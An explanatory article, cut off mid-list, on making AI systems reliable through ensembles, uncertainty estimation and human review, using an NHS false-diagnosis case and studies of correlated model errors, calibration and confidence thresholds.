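# Combining ensembles, uncertainty estimation and human oversight to make AI systems reliable

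## What makes an AI system reliable, and what can be done about its errors?

Most current AI systems are built with machine learning, so their behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. These systems make mistakes, which their makers can rarely list in advance. Users have three usual remedies. They can consult an ensemble, which is several models, or several runs of one model, whose outputs a program merges into one answer. They can have the system attach a confidence score to each answer, a number meant to show how likely the answer is to be correct. Or they can use human oversight, in which people monitor the system and can correct or stop it. Each of these is a mitigation, which is any measure that prevents errors, catches them or limits their harm. An application's combination is the set of mitigations it uses together, along with their settings.

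### A false diagnosis on file

Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes how one AI error reached a patient. A healthy man in London, in his mid-twenties, got a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. His doctors' practice used Annie, an Anima Health tool that processes incoming medical documents and suggests a summary and codes for the patient's record. Around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, Annie produced a summary that did not mention tonsillitis but listed chest pain, likely angina, type 2 diabetes and a set of drugs with their doses. The summary gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City.

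As a safeguard, the practice required a person to review every summary before filing it. The reviewer spotted the mistake and began to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. The false diagnosis then stayed in the record like any other entry, and presumably led to the screening invitation. By luck, the man had a blood test booked for the day after he opened the letter, and the nurse asked about his diabetes.

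A representative of the NHS, the British public health service, called the episode a one-off human error. An NHS employee who spoke to Nolan thought such slips more or less bound to happen when the software's summaries are that wrong. Both descriptions fit the facts, but they lead to different repairs: a more careful reviewer, or a better model. (A third repair would be a screen on which nobody can save the uncorrected version by accident.)

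The same weakness exists elsewhere in the service. TNW's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes tools that write up consultations and rely on patients to check the notes by reading their letters closely. A wrong entry can also mislead other software that uses the record. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested this by inserting AI-written text with hedged, unsupported diagnoses into hospital records and having language models summarise them. The diagnoses appeared in the summaries, and standard quality measures did not detect them. Because the inserted text was synthetic, the experiment shows that errors can spread this way, but not how often they do.

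### Reliable at what, and under which conditions

Reliability is how dependably a system does what a stated task requires, under the conditions in which people use it, so one bad summary is not enough to tell whether Annie is reliable. Engineers have long defined reliability in similar terms. NIST, the US standards institute, adopts the definition in an international standard, under which a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. SCAI's *Reliability & Trustworthiness*, a statement from a Singapore conference on AI, adds that the system should keep meeting its requirements when the environment is new or changing.

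A claim of reliability needs to specify a task, a set of operating conditions and an error rate that the user can tolerate. Suppose a summariser gets one document in a hundred wrong. That may be fine for routing letters to doctors, who will notice a stray one. But if the same tool writes diagnoses into permanent records at a practice that handles 200 documents a day, it produces about two false summaries a day. The tolerable rate also depends on the system around the model. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *READY or Not* that 80% accuracy alone doesn't determine whether an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks) is ready for use, because it matters whether anyone can pick out the wrong 20%.

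An AI system with high average accuracy can still be unreliable on parts of its task. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) includes a test of a language-model program that extracts social facts, such as housing stability and substance use, from clinical notes. Over 81 notes and 28 categories, the program agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category. A clinic that needed only the worst category would get much less accurate results than it would expect from the average.

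An average is also silent on how bad the errors are and whether anyone could have seen them coming. Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four aspects:

- Consistency means that the system behaves the same way when someone runs the same case again.
- Robustness means that performance holds up, or declines gently, when a user rephrases a request or a database fails to respond.
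- Predictability means that users can tell which answers are likely to be wrong.
- Limited severity means that the damage from a failure stays within bounds the user can accept.

None of these is sufficient alone. A system that returns the same wrong answer every time is perfectly consistent.

### Where a mitigation can act

The London error passed several points at which something could have stopped it, and mitigations sort naturally by where along that path they act.

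Some remedies apply before the system answers. A developer can use a better model, or ground the model in documents, which means requiring it to base its answer on source text supplied with the question. If Annie had been required to quote the line of the hospital letter that supported each diagnosis, there would have been no line to quote for diabetes. The software might have invented one, but a simple program can check whether a quoted line appears in the letter.

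Other measures act on the answer itself, including ensembles, confidence scores and automatic tests. The tests can be very simple. For example, a postcode lookup would have stopped a summary from Health City. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of a textbook on machine learning in production, describes similar guardrails, such as banning certain words from suggested email replies and rejecting predictions that fall outside a fixed range.

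Human review is the form of oversight in which a person checks individual outputs or actions. It happens after the system answers, and the London practice relied on it. According to the textbook chapter, frequent prompts wear reviewers down until they dismiss the prompts without reading them.

The remaining mitigations limit the consequences of errors. Permissions restrict what a system may do by itself. The letter would not have gone out if a clinician had to confirm each AI-drafted diagnosis before it could trigger an invitation. Reversible actions make errors easy to undo, as when someone resets a thermostat that chose the wrong temperature, but some harms, such as a death in a train collision, are permanent. Fallbacks keep a reduced service going. For example, a driverless train that loses its laser sensor can continue on cameras, at lower speed and with more distance to obstacles. A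 separate controller can also detect the effects of a bad decision and respond, for instance by braking when a motion sensor registers that the train is leaning dangerously in a curve.

Where a safeguard sits determines what has to go right for it to work. Ensembles, confidence scores and reviewers protect people only when something marks the answer as doubtful or someone notices that it is wrong. A fence along the track, or a platform door that opens only when a train is in the station, protects people even when nobody has noticed that the obstacle detector failed.

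### Measuring errors and checks

An ensemble helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Error correlation measures how strongly two models tend to be wrong on the same cases. If two models are each wrong on 10 cases in 100 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one case. If they are wrong on the same 10, the second model adds nothing. The share of cases on which every member is wrong is the ensemble's co-failure rate, which is about 1% in the first example and 10% in the second.

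Many AI systems can make the same mistake. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 16 AI systems audited hospital records. One patient had cirrhosis and fluid in the abdomen, and the answer to the audit question depended on whether that fluid was infected. Nobody had taken a sample, so the correct verdict was that the record lacked the data. Thirteen systems gave a definite verdict anyway, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Twelve of them gave the same verdict, so a majority vote over all 16 would have been wrong.

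Confidence scores can be good in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. Scores are well calibrated when they match accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. They discriminate well when right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. A system that is right on 75% of cases and gives every answer 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user decide which answers to check. If a system instead gave 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one, it would be poorly calibrated, but a user could find all the errors by checking the answers scored below 97%.

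Suppose an audit system receives 1,000 records, answers 700 and sends the other 300 to a clinician because its confidence in them is too low. Sending a case to a person or another system is called deferral, while declining to answer is called abstention. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles without doing either, here 70%.

Suppose 35 of the 700 unreviewed answers are wrong. The clinician reviews the other 300 draft answers, of which 100 are wrong, and corrects 60. The catch rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs shown to a reviewer that the reviewer corrects, is therefore 60%. With 35 unreviewed errors and 40 that the clinician missed, 75 of the 1,000 cases are still wrong. The residual error rate, the share of all cases still wrong after every mitigation, is therefore 7.5%. This optimistically assumes that the clinician never changes a right answer to a wrong one. A flawless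 clinician could reduce the rate only to 3.5%, because the clinician never sees the other 35 errors.

Sixty percent may be too high for some kinds of review. *One note in three* (2026), a count of errors in notes from three AI scribes, cites a vendor's comparison in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. If every automated finding was real, the clinicians noticed at most about a quarter of the faulty notes. That assumption is questionable because the vendor was testing its own product.

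All of these figures come from particular cases and can change when the cases do. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases engineers used to build or test a system and those it processes in use. A train's obstacle detector may detect adults on the track very well but miss children because its training images showed no children.

### Why AI errors are unlike wear

Engineers who work with steel can treat failure as largely a matter of chance. An axle's chance of breaking depends on its condition and is mostly independent of whether other axles break, so spare parts give real protection. If two independent parts each fail one time in a thousand, both fail about one time in a million.

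Software seldom behaves like this. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in an online vocabulary of engineering terms, covers the contrasting case: a failure tied deterministically to a cause, which persists until someone changes the design, the procedures or some other relevant factor. Much of what goes wrong in a learned model is of this sort. The example in *Planning for Mistakes* is an obstacle detector with 99.99% average accuracy that consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. For a person in a wheelchair the average is irrelevant. Running the detector again will not help, and a second detector with the same training images probably has the same gap. (An attacker who searches for such gaps on purpose can make the average meaningless for everyone.)

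Language models' output varies from run to run, so some of their errors are due to chance. Chatrath and colleagues put 148 of their audit cases to five systems, three times each. The systems gave the same wrong verdict all three times on 13.5% to 20.9% of cases. Overall error rates were 27% to 39%, so roughly half to two thirds of the wrong answers came from these cases. Asking repeatedly and taking the most common verdict cannot correct those errors. The 148 cases included an unusually large share that the record could not settle, so the proportion of repeated errors may well differ in other sets of cases.

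A recurring error does more damage when its cause also makes the safeguards fail. This is called a common-cause failure. For example, a scan that is too faint to read can mislead the model, a second model and the clinician who checks their answer against the same scan.

### General techniques or a combination for each application

A developer can build ensembles, confidence scores and review queues without a particular application in mind. According to one view, these techniques work on any task with right and wrong answers, so an organisation that applies them well will reach the reliability it needs, whether it reads scans or insurance claims. On this view, a hospital may send more cases to people than a call centre does, but both would use the same components in the same arrangement.

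The opposing view is that each application needs its own combination of methods. Applications differ in which inputs cause trouble, how much harm an error does, whether anyone on hand can recognise a wrong answer, and whether anyone can undo a wrong action. If those differences are large enough, measures that protect a railway will do little for a medical record, and adjusting thresholds will not fix that because the measures themselves are unsuitable.

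If general techniques are enough to make AI systems reliable, a vendor can do most of the work once and sell it to everybody. Otherwise, every hospital, bank and railway has to study its own errors before it can know what to install, which takes more money and labour.

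## When do several models make fewer mistakes than one?

The first general technique is the ensemble, in which several models vote on an answer. The argument for it is that different models make different mistakes, so a vote should cancel occasional wrong answers. In practice, a vote is nearly always more accurate than its average member but usually no more accurate than its best member, so a team that knows which model is best could use that one alone.

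### Ways of combining answers

In a majority vote, every member answers the same question and a program returns the answer that more than half of them gave. A plurality vote returns the most common answer, even if fewer than half of the members gave it.

Repeated sampling gets its votes from a single model. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a program can ask one model the same question 30 times and return the most common final answer. In routing, a program called a router reads each question and chooses one model to answer it, so there is no vote. A bank might send balance enquiries to a cheap model and tax questions to a stronger one. In a cascade, the cheap model always answers first, and the program uses the expensive one only if that answer looks doubtful.

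The natural way to combine numerical answers is to average them, a method much older than computers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, cite Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The guesses varied widely, but their median was within 0.8% of the true weight. Before language models, a standard version in machine learning was the deep ensemble. Engineers train the same neural network several times from different random starting points and average the copies' probabilities. If one copy gives a 90% chance that a scan shows a tumour and two others give 40% and 50%, the ensemble gives 60%. Averaging reduces the random errors of individual training runs, but it can't make up for a gap in the training data that all the copies share.

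### Condorcet's theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often a group reaches the right decision. Suppose three voters are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, so knowing that one voter is wrong on a question gives no information about whether the others are. All three are right with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 24.3%. The majority is right 97.2% of the time, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. With five such voters, the majority is right 99.1% of the time.

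For an odd number n of independent voters with accuracy p, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than n/2,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j voters are right. Condorcet's theorem is that this probability approaches 1 as n grows, provided p is above one half. If p is below one half, it approaches 0, and a bigger group is more reliably wrong.

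That second case matters even for accurate models. A model that is right on 90% of all questions may be right on only 20% of some subset, such as questions that involve a popular misconception. If the other models in the ensemble share the misconception, each extra vote makes the ensemble more likely to choose the wrong answer on those questions.

### What correlation does to a vote

Independence is a poor description of language models, which learn from much of the same text by similar methods. To measure the overlap between two models, write down a 1 for each question a model gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right, and compute the ordinary correlation between the two lists. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models are wrong on exactly the same questions. When k models have an average correlation ρ between pairs, their effective number of votes is

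k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same town tend to give similar answers and so provide less information than the same number of people chosen independently. Nine models with a ρ of 0.4 provide as much information as 9/4.2, or about 2.1, independent votes. Each added model helps less than the one before, and the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.5 votes.

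Effective votes measure information, and a user wants to know the error rate. For that, statisticians use a one-factor model, in which model i has a hidden score on each question,

Sᵢ = m + √ρ·U + √(1 − ρ)·ξᵢ,

and answers correctly when the score is above zero. U is the part of the question's difficulty that all the models share, ξᵢ is the model's own luck, and m sets its accuracy. U and ξᵢ both follow a standard bell curve. With more and more voters the private luck cancels out, but U remains because it is the same for everyone. The error rate of an endlessly large vote is therefore

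Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where p is each member's accuracy, Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ.

Suppose each model is right on 80% of questions and ρ is 0.6, a figure chosen for illustration. Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84 and √0.6 is 0.77, so their ratio is 1.09. About 14% of a bell curve lies below −1.09, so voting can reduce the error rate from 20% to only about 14%, however many models vote. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) proved in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that, under the same statistical assumptions, no other way of combining the answers can lower the error rate further. They measured an average ρ of 0.55 among 12 language models on medical exam questions, and 0.90 among models that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. With a ρ of 0.90, voting in the example would reduce the error rate from 20% to only about 19%.

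The formula for effective votes uses the correlation between the lists of 0s and 1s, while the formula for the error floor uses the correlation between the hidden scores, which is normally higher for the same data. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) computed both for 67 models on competition mathematics and got 0.53 for the lists and 0.78 for the hidden scores. An earlier version of that analysis used the lower number in the one-factor model, which inflated one result more than tenfold.

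### How independent real models are

Developers often use panels of language models to grade other models' work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how much such a panel adds. The nine judges came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main task, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The 1,000 test items came from a dataset in which each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses.

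On the main collection, individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of items, and the average correlation between pairs was 0.39. The nine judges therefore provided 2.18 effective votes. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, although independent errors would have produced less than one item of the latter sort. The panel's accuracy was far below what independent judges of the same quality would achieve:

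| Test | Panel vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main collection) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the main collection the panel's lead of 0.2 points is within noise, and on the other three tests the best judge wins outright.

Kohli tried the obvious fixes. Rewording the prompt or making the output more random left the number of effective votes almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93, apparently because the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of two other judges, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Across the four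 tests, the best stable method of giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent prediction.

One objection is that many of these items are ambiguous, so that a judge's "error" may be a reasonable minority reading. That probably explains some of the overlap. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Unanimity was less reassuring than it looks, too. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, against about 0.02% for independent judges. (They were wrong far more often when they disagreed, so disagreement can still serve as a sign of doubt.)

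Other tests show much the same pattern. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports on five-model ensembles over ten benchmarks. The average member answered 65.5% of questions correctly, compared with 78.1% for a plurality vote and 84.7% for the best member. The researchers identified the best member on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, so the selection did not inflate its score. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that a three-model vote beat its strongest member in 10% of trios on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, in 5% on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and in 0.6% on MuSiQue, which requires chaining several facts.

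### The ceiling on votes and routers

A vote can fail because no member of the pool has the right answer, or because a member has it but is outvoted. Chen separates the two with the co-failure rate β, which is how often every member is wrong at once. No vote, router or cascade can have an accuracy above 1 − β, because these methods always return some member's answer, which is wrong whenever all the members are wrong. So a pool can improve on its best member's accuracy by at most that member's error rate minus β.

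The 67 models came from 21 providers and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 competition mathematics questions, the best model was right on 83.6%. Every model was wrong on the same 17 questions, so β was 5.2% and the ceiling was 94.8%, which left at most 11.2 points to gain. Because 17 is a small count, the true β could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed on the same five, or 7.9%.

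Developers usually report pairwise correlation instead, and Chen proved that it cannot reveal β once a pool has three or more members. Here is his example as two pools of three models, X, Y and Z, each answering four yes-or-no questions:

| Question | Wrong in pool A | Wrong in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | X and Y | X |
| 3 | X and Z | Y |
| 4 | Y and Z | Z |

In both pools, each model is wrong on two of the four questions and each pair is wrong together on one. Independent errors would give the same overlap, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet β is 0 in pool A and 25% in pool B. A high ceiling also doesn't guarantee an accurate majority vote. In pool A, a perfect router would get all four questions right, but a majority vote gets only question 1 right. In pool B, the vote gets three right, as many as a perfect router would.

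Real pools resemble pool B more than their correlations suggest. When Chen fitted the one-factor model to the mathematics results, it predicted a β of 2.1%, less than half the observed 5.2%. A fit that used every pair's own correlation predicted 2.3%. There was no shortfall for pairs, but it grew with the size of the pool. A plausible explanation is that every model fails on a small core of questions, which pairwise figures can't show. Turkmen and colleagues found that a similar statistical model fitted their pool of 12 models well, perhaps because the pool was smaller.

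*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A vote of all 15 answered 84.3% correctly, about ten points better than the average model but worse than four of the models on their own. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is the ceiling for choosing among their answers. The vote fell well short of that ceiling because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

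There were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong. Two had "both" or "none of the above" as the right answer, and the models tended to choose a concrete option instead. One depended on a government resolution that the prompt did not include. The other two were ambiguous or depended on contested legal doctrine. Adding more models would not supply the missing resolution, but a system that looks up the source might.

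Manrique and colleagues probably overstate what the models know when they conclude that the models collectively know the answers but that no vote can recover them. If 15 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Real models don't guess independently, but on 22 questions only one to three of the 15 were right, and some of those correct answers must have been lucky. Without these 22 questions, the share of questions that at least one model answered correctly falls to 91.1%, barely above the best model's score.

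Chen found direct evidence that the answer format matters. On each of 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models answered correctly. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers. All 18 were wrong on ten of the 79 questions with complete results, a β of 12.7%. The smaller pool accounts for some of the rise, since 18 models are more likely to all fail than 52. But the average accuracy of the 11 models that took both versions also fell, from 66% to 51%. Five language models graded the written answers, and β is 3.8% if one grader's approval is enough and 24.1% if all five must approve. A developer who tests an ensemble on multiple-choice questions and then uses it to write free text will therefore expect too much from it.

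Routers face the same ceiling and fall far short of it. Chen built four for a pool of 15 models in which perfect routing would have added 4.4 points to the best model's accuracy. The simplest captured about 9% of that gain, which is indistinguishable from no gain. Two more elaborate ones did worse than always using the best model. The fourth, a language model that saw each question and a description of every model's strengths, always chose the best overall model. The wording of a question apparently gives little indication of which strong model will answer it correctly. Routers can still save money by sending easy work to cheap models.

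### Where combining does help

Voting works much better when the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a model, asked the same question many times, gives the right answer 40% of the time and four different wrong answers 15% of the time each. The most common answer across many samples will almost always be right, even though any one sample is more likely to be wrong. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost always be wrong. Repetition therefore could not correct the hospital-record audits in which systems gave the same wrong verdict three times out of three.

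Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this on 13 open-weight models, with up to 30 samples per question. Eleven answered before explaining, as the prompt requested, and taking 30 samples changed their accuracy by at most one point. The other two reasoned first despite the prompt, and they gained 7.2 and 2.8 points. A likely reason is that slips in a long calculation can produce many different answers, while an immediate answer tends to be the same each time. Making one model's output more random did not help, because the extra variety was among the wrong answers. Leading models now usually reason before they answer, so the larger gains probably better indicate what repeated sampling can do today.

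Accuracy rose much more when models could read each other's answers and revise their own. On school mathematics, the gain was almost the same with one fellow model (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6 points), so much of the improvement may have come from giving each model a second attempt at the problem.

Voting also helps when the members are about equally good and fail on different questions. Chen took six models of similar accuracy and compared votes among three different models with votes among three samples of the best one. The mixed trios scored 2.7 points higher on average on MMLU-Pro, though a repeat on mathematics gave a smaller gain that could be due to chance. When trios were not matched for accuracy, voting did worse than using the best member alone, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. Across all 455 possible trios from the 15-model pool, the vote scored on average ten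 points below the trio's best member on the harder test and two points below on the easier one.

Even a weak model can occasionally improve an ensemble. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, the best five-model vote scored 92.5%, compared with 90.0% for the best single model, a difference of about nine questions in 359. One of the five was a very small model that was right on some questions where stronger models were wrong. But the researchers chose this combination after seeing its results on the same questions, so 2.5 points is the most one could hope to gain on new ones.

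The largest gains come on tasks where a program can check the answer. If the answer is code that can be run against good tests, or a proof that can be verified mechanically, one right answer in the pool is enough without a vote. If each attempt independently succeeds 20% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the gain is smaller, but still considerable. On the school mathematics problems, Fortuna and Bertalanič's models were right on 34% of single attempts, and at least one of 30 attempts was right on 54% of problems. A plurality vote over the same attempts did little better than a single attempt.

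Combining models can help more with numerical estimates than with labels, because an estimate that is too high can cancel one that is too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave five small models from different developers a set of rough-estimation problems, such as how much of something a country uses in a year. The average model was off by a factor of about 90, the best model by about 63, and the averaged estimate by about 28. Some of the reference answers were implausible, so these figures are useful mainly for comparison. On questions with right and wrong answers, a vote of the same five models scored 2.5 points below the strongest of them. Averaging many samples from one model improved its estimates only a little, because about 87% of its squared error was a bias that it repeated on every attempt.

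Finally, a vote is useful when a team can't tell which model is best. Finding the best one requires cases with known answers, and a team without any may pick a bad model by accident. Voting gives some protection against this, because the vote makes fewer mistakes than the average member.

### Choosing the members

Turkmen and colleagues proved that if models' errors were independent, the best ensemble of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a model's value depends on which models are already in the ensemble. Their method starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the candidate that contributes the most new information about the right answer, as measured on cases with known answers.

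On the medical questions, the four most accurate models were all from OpenAI. The new method chose two of them and then added strong models from other developers. Its five-model ensemble had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for an ensemble of the five most accurate models. A third method, which penalised similarity more heavily, chose a model with 66% accuracy as its second member and did worse than both. These differences are small for the effort involved. The best single model had an error rate of about 17%, so even the new method's ensemble removed less than one error in twenty.

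Choosing models from different companies is a popular shortcut, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, a study from November 2026, explain why it disappoints. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of cases on which both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is how often both models would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is the excess due to correlation. If two models are each wrong on 20% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, each term is 4%, so both models are wrong on 8% of cases. Replacing one of them with a model that has a correlation of only 0.15 but is wrong on 30% of cases raises the first term to 6% and lowers the second to 2.75%. Both models are then wrong on 8.75% of cases, slightly more than before,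 even though the pair is more diverse.

Gorbett and colleagues applied the formula to pairs of 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. They read the models' verdicts with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Each term of the formula accounted for about half of the shared errors, meaning false claims that both models accepted. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer learns far more by measuring a particular pair than by looking at who made the models.

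Measuring how often models share errors normally requires known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to count some shared errors without them. They present each model with a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. The count is only a minimum because, without known answers, two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one look the same as two models that are both right.

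A developer with even a modest set of labelled cases from the application can run every candidate model on them and record which cases each gets wrong. The most that any vote or router could add is the best model's error rate minus the co-failure rate, which is the share of cases that every model gets wrong. If that gain is too small to justify the extra models, there is no reason to build an ensemble. If it is large enough, *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends dropping members that are much weaker than the rest, or giving accurate ones more weight, and then comparing the result with the best single model on validation data. The comparison should use cases that played no part in choosing the members, because the best of hundreds of possible ensembles will look good on the original cases partly by luck. If the ensemble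 doesn't do better, the advice is to keep the single model.

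## Can a system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

An ensemble can correct a wrong answer only if enough of its members get it right. A confidence score can't correct an answer, but it can show which answers to hold back or check. Current methods do this fairly well on factual questions. Given a right answer and a wrong one, the best methods score the right one higher slightly more than 80% of the time. They do much worse on mistakes that a model makes every time, because the model answers as consistently and confidently from a false belief as from a true one.

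### Calibration and discrimination on ten cases

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets eight right, and two methods score the same ten answers.

| Case | Answer | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 80% | 99% |
| 2 | right | 80% | 98% |
| 3 | right | 80% | 97% |
| 4 | right | 80% | 96% |
| 5 | right | 80% | 95% |
| 6 | right | 80% | 94% |
| 7 | right | 80% | 93% |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 92% |
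| 9 | right | 80% | 91% |
| 10 | wrong | 80% | 90% |

Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the two errors, because it gives every answer the same 80%. Score B is badly calibrated, with an average of 94.5% that is 14.5 points too high, but a user who checks the three answers with the lowest B scores will find both errors.

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. With groups ten points wide, the error is 0 for Score A and 14.5 points for Score B.

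The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The table contains 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Score B orders all but one of them correctly (it ranks case 8 above case 9), so its AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. Score A ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as a coin flip.

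Real scores can come close to Score A. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5-mini questions about short passages and had it state its confidence in each answer. The model answered correctly 95.6% of the time, with a calibration error of only 1 point, but the AUROC was 0.68.

Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor discrimination. If answers scored at about 95% turn out to be right 80% of the time, the system can display 80% instead. This correction keeps the answers in the same order, so it does not improve discrimination.

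### Choosing a threshold

To use a score for abstention, a developer needs a threshold below which the system doesn't answer. The risk-coverage curve shows what each threshold would do. The developer runs the system on cases with known answers, sorts the answers from highest score to lowest, and computes the error rate for the top answer alone, the top two, the top three and so on. Each step adds a point to the curve, with coverage on one axis and the error rate among accepted answers on the other. For Score B, the last four points are:

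| Lowest score accepted | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 70% | 0% |
| 92% | 80% | 12.5% |
| 91% | 90% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 100% | 20% |

The developer picks the largest coverage at which the error rate is still tolerable and uses the score at that point as the threshold. A team that tolerates 12% errors would set the threshold at 91% and answer nine cases in ten, while a team that tolerates only 5% would have to set it at 93% and answer seven in ten. The score doesn't need to be calibrated, because only the order of the answers matters.

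Ten cases are far too few for this in practice. Even if the true error rate were 35%, seven answers would all be right about one time in twenty. The developer also chose the threshold because it looked good on these cases, so it needs testing on new ones.

Some applications have no suitable threshold. If a few of the model's most confident answers are wrong, raising the threshold discards correct answers but keeps those errors, so the error rate is high even at the strictest thresholds. How often this happens depends a good deal on where the confidence score comes from.

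### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a probability for the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is about 0.68. This takes almost no extra computation because the model already calculates the token probabilities, but many commercial providers don't reveal them.

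Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested the method on a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The AUROC was about 0.84 on trivia, reading comprehension and school mathematics, and 0.67 on yes-or-no questions.

Token probability can be misleading because it measures how expected a particular wording is. A model that is certain about the capital of France may split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris", so each looks doubtful. Long answers also get lower probabilities than short ones, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. Developers often average over the tokens to reduce this effect.

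### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, which can be done with any model. When Hobelsberger and colleagues tried this with a small model on school mathematics, it was right 65% of the time but gave an average confidence of 98.8%. Its confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.55). A confident tone may be part of the style models learn in training, whether or not the answer is right.

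How a model is asked for its confidence makes a large difference to its calibration. Wang and Zhang asked a small Qwen model questions that require combining several facts, and requested an answer and a confidence figure for each. Its accuracy was 26%, with a calibration error of 64 points. When they instead asked for several candidate answers plus "none of the above", with probabilities adding up to 100%, accuracy hardly changed but the calibration error fell to 20 points. Having to divide a fixed total apparently makes it harder for the model to give 95% to its first answer.

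### Agreement between samples

If a model gives a different answer each time someone asks the same question, it is probably guessing. Counting different answers is harder than it sounds, because the same answer can appear in many wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring variation in meaning:

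1. The program asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples.
2. A language model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" end up together.
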